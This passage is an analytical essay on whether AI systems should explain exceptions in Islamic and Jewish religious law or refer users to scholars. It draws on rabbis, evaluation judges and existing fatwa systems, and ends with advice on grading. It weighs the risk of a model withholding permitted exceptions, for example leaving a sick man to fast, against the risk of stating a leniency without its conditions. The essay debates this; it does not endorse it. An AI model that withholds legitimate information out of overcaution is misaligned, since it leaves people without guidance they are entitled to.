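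All these countermeasures depend on a correct key. In one of Kadous and Olsen's scenarios, a user wants to reconcile two brothers by falsely telling each that the other spoke affectionately of him. Ansari cited a genuine concession for untruths that make peace and wrote the messages, and the judges gave this response the lowest rating. Kadous and Olsen consider it a misuse of the concession. But jurists have disagreed about whether the concession covers outright invention or only ambiguous wording, so the judges may have penalised a defensible answer. Training on that rating would teach a model to withhold a permission that some jurists grant.

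### Should an AI system apply these exceptions at all?

Many religious authorities would send the person to a scholar. Elmahjub and colleagues report that Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Muslim organisation in Indonesia, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas because they lack a human mufti's wisdom and intuition. According to an answer on Yeshiva.co about Jewish law, a machine may one day be trustworthy for settled information, but dilemmas with conflicting factors or personal sensitivities need human sages because the Torah gives such decisions to them. Requests for an exception are usually dilemmas of this kind, so this argument would leave them to sages even if the machine never made a mistake.

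Klapper objected on grounds of responsibility, asking who brings the sin offering if a ruling is wrong. A person who consults a rabbi can transfer some of the responsibility to him, but an AI system cannot accept any. Zach Fish, who builds AI tools for Jewish texts, worried that a model would find one article in which a rabbi was lenient to somebody going through a hard time, and copy the leniency without understanding the case. IlmHub's *What is a Fatwa & Who is a Mufti?* mentions a reading of one report from the Prophet according to which a person who knowingly asks someone unqualified bears the sin himself.

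The first argument for answering is that it widens access. Rabbi Gil Student, who moderated the discussion, noted that not everyone is comfortable asking a rabbi, and expected people to ask AI systems regardless of what rabbis advised. His team had considered a chatbot that would only quote lectures, but was told that people wanted an answer. Klapper himself expected that AI systems would fairly soon do better than a local rabbi on the vast majority of questions, partly because they have endless patience.

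Withholding the exceptions also has risks. If a model tells a sick man only that fasting in Ramadan is obligatory and refers him to a scholar for anything further, he may fast and harm himself before he finds one.

Klapper's view that the person who acts is ultimately responsible, even after asking a rabbi, weakens his point about responsibility as an argument for silence. It supports a clear warning that the model cannot take over the decision, but not necessarily a refusal to explain the exception. Fish's worry is more serious, because a leniency stated without its conditions can mislead anyone who does not know them. The argument on Yeshiva.co is that only a human sage may decide a hard case. Anyone who accepts this has a reason for referral however accurate the model becomes.

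Some existing systems combine the two approaches. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot uses only fatwas that scholars have already checked, and connects the user to a live scholar when those fatwas don't cover a question. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that people used about 1.9 million times in less than a year. Its designers instruct it to state the scope and assumptions of a ruling, and they recommend a qualified scholar for personal or high-stakes matters. They warn that users may still overlook the conditions, but their accuracy tests do not measure how often this happens.

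A grader can mark an answer without settling this dispute by scoring the ruling and recording separately whether the model referred the person to a scholar. For the second borrower, "It depends on whether you can borrow without interest, so take that fact to a mufti" gives the decisive condition and respects the mufti's role, while "Please consult a scholar" doesn't tell him what to find out. A tester who believes that only scholars may apply exceptions could require the referral in every such case, as long as the answer key records that choice and exempts emergencies.
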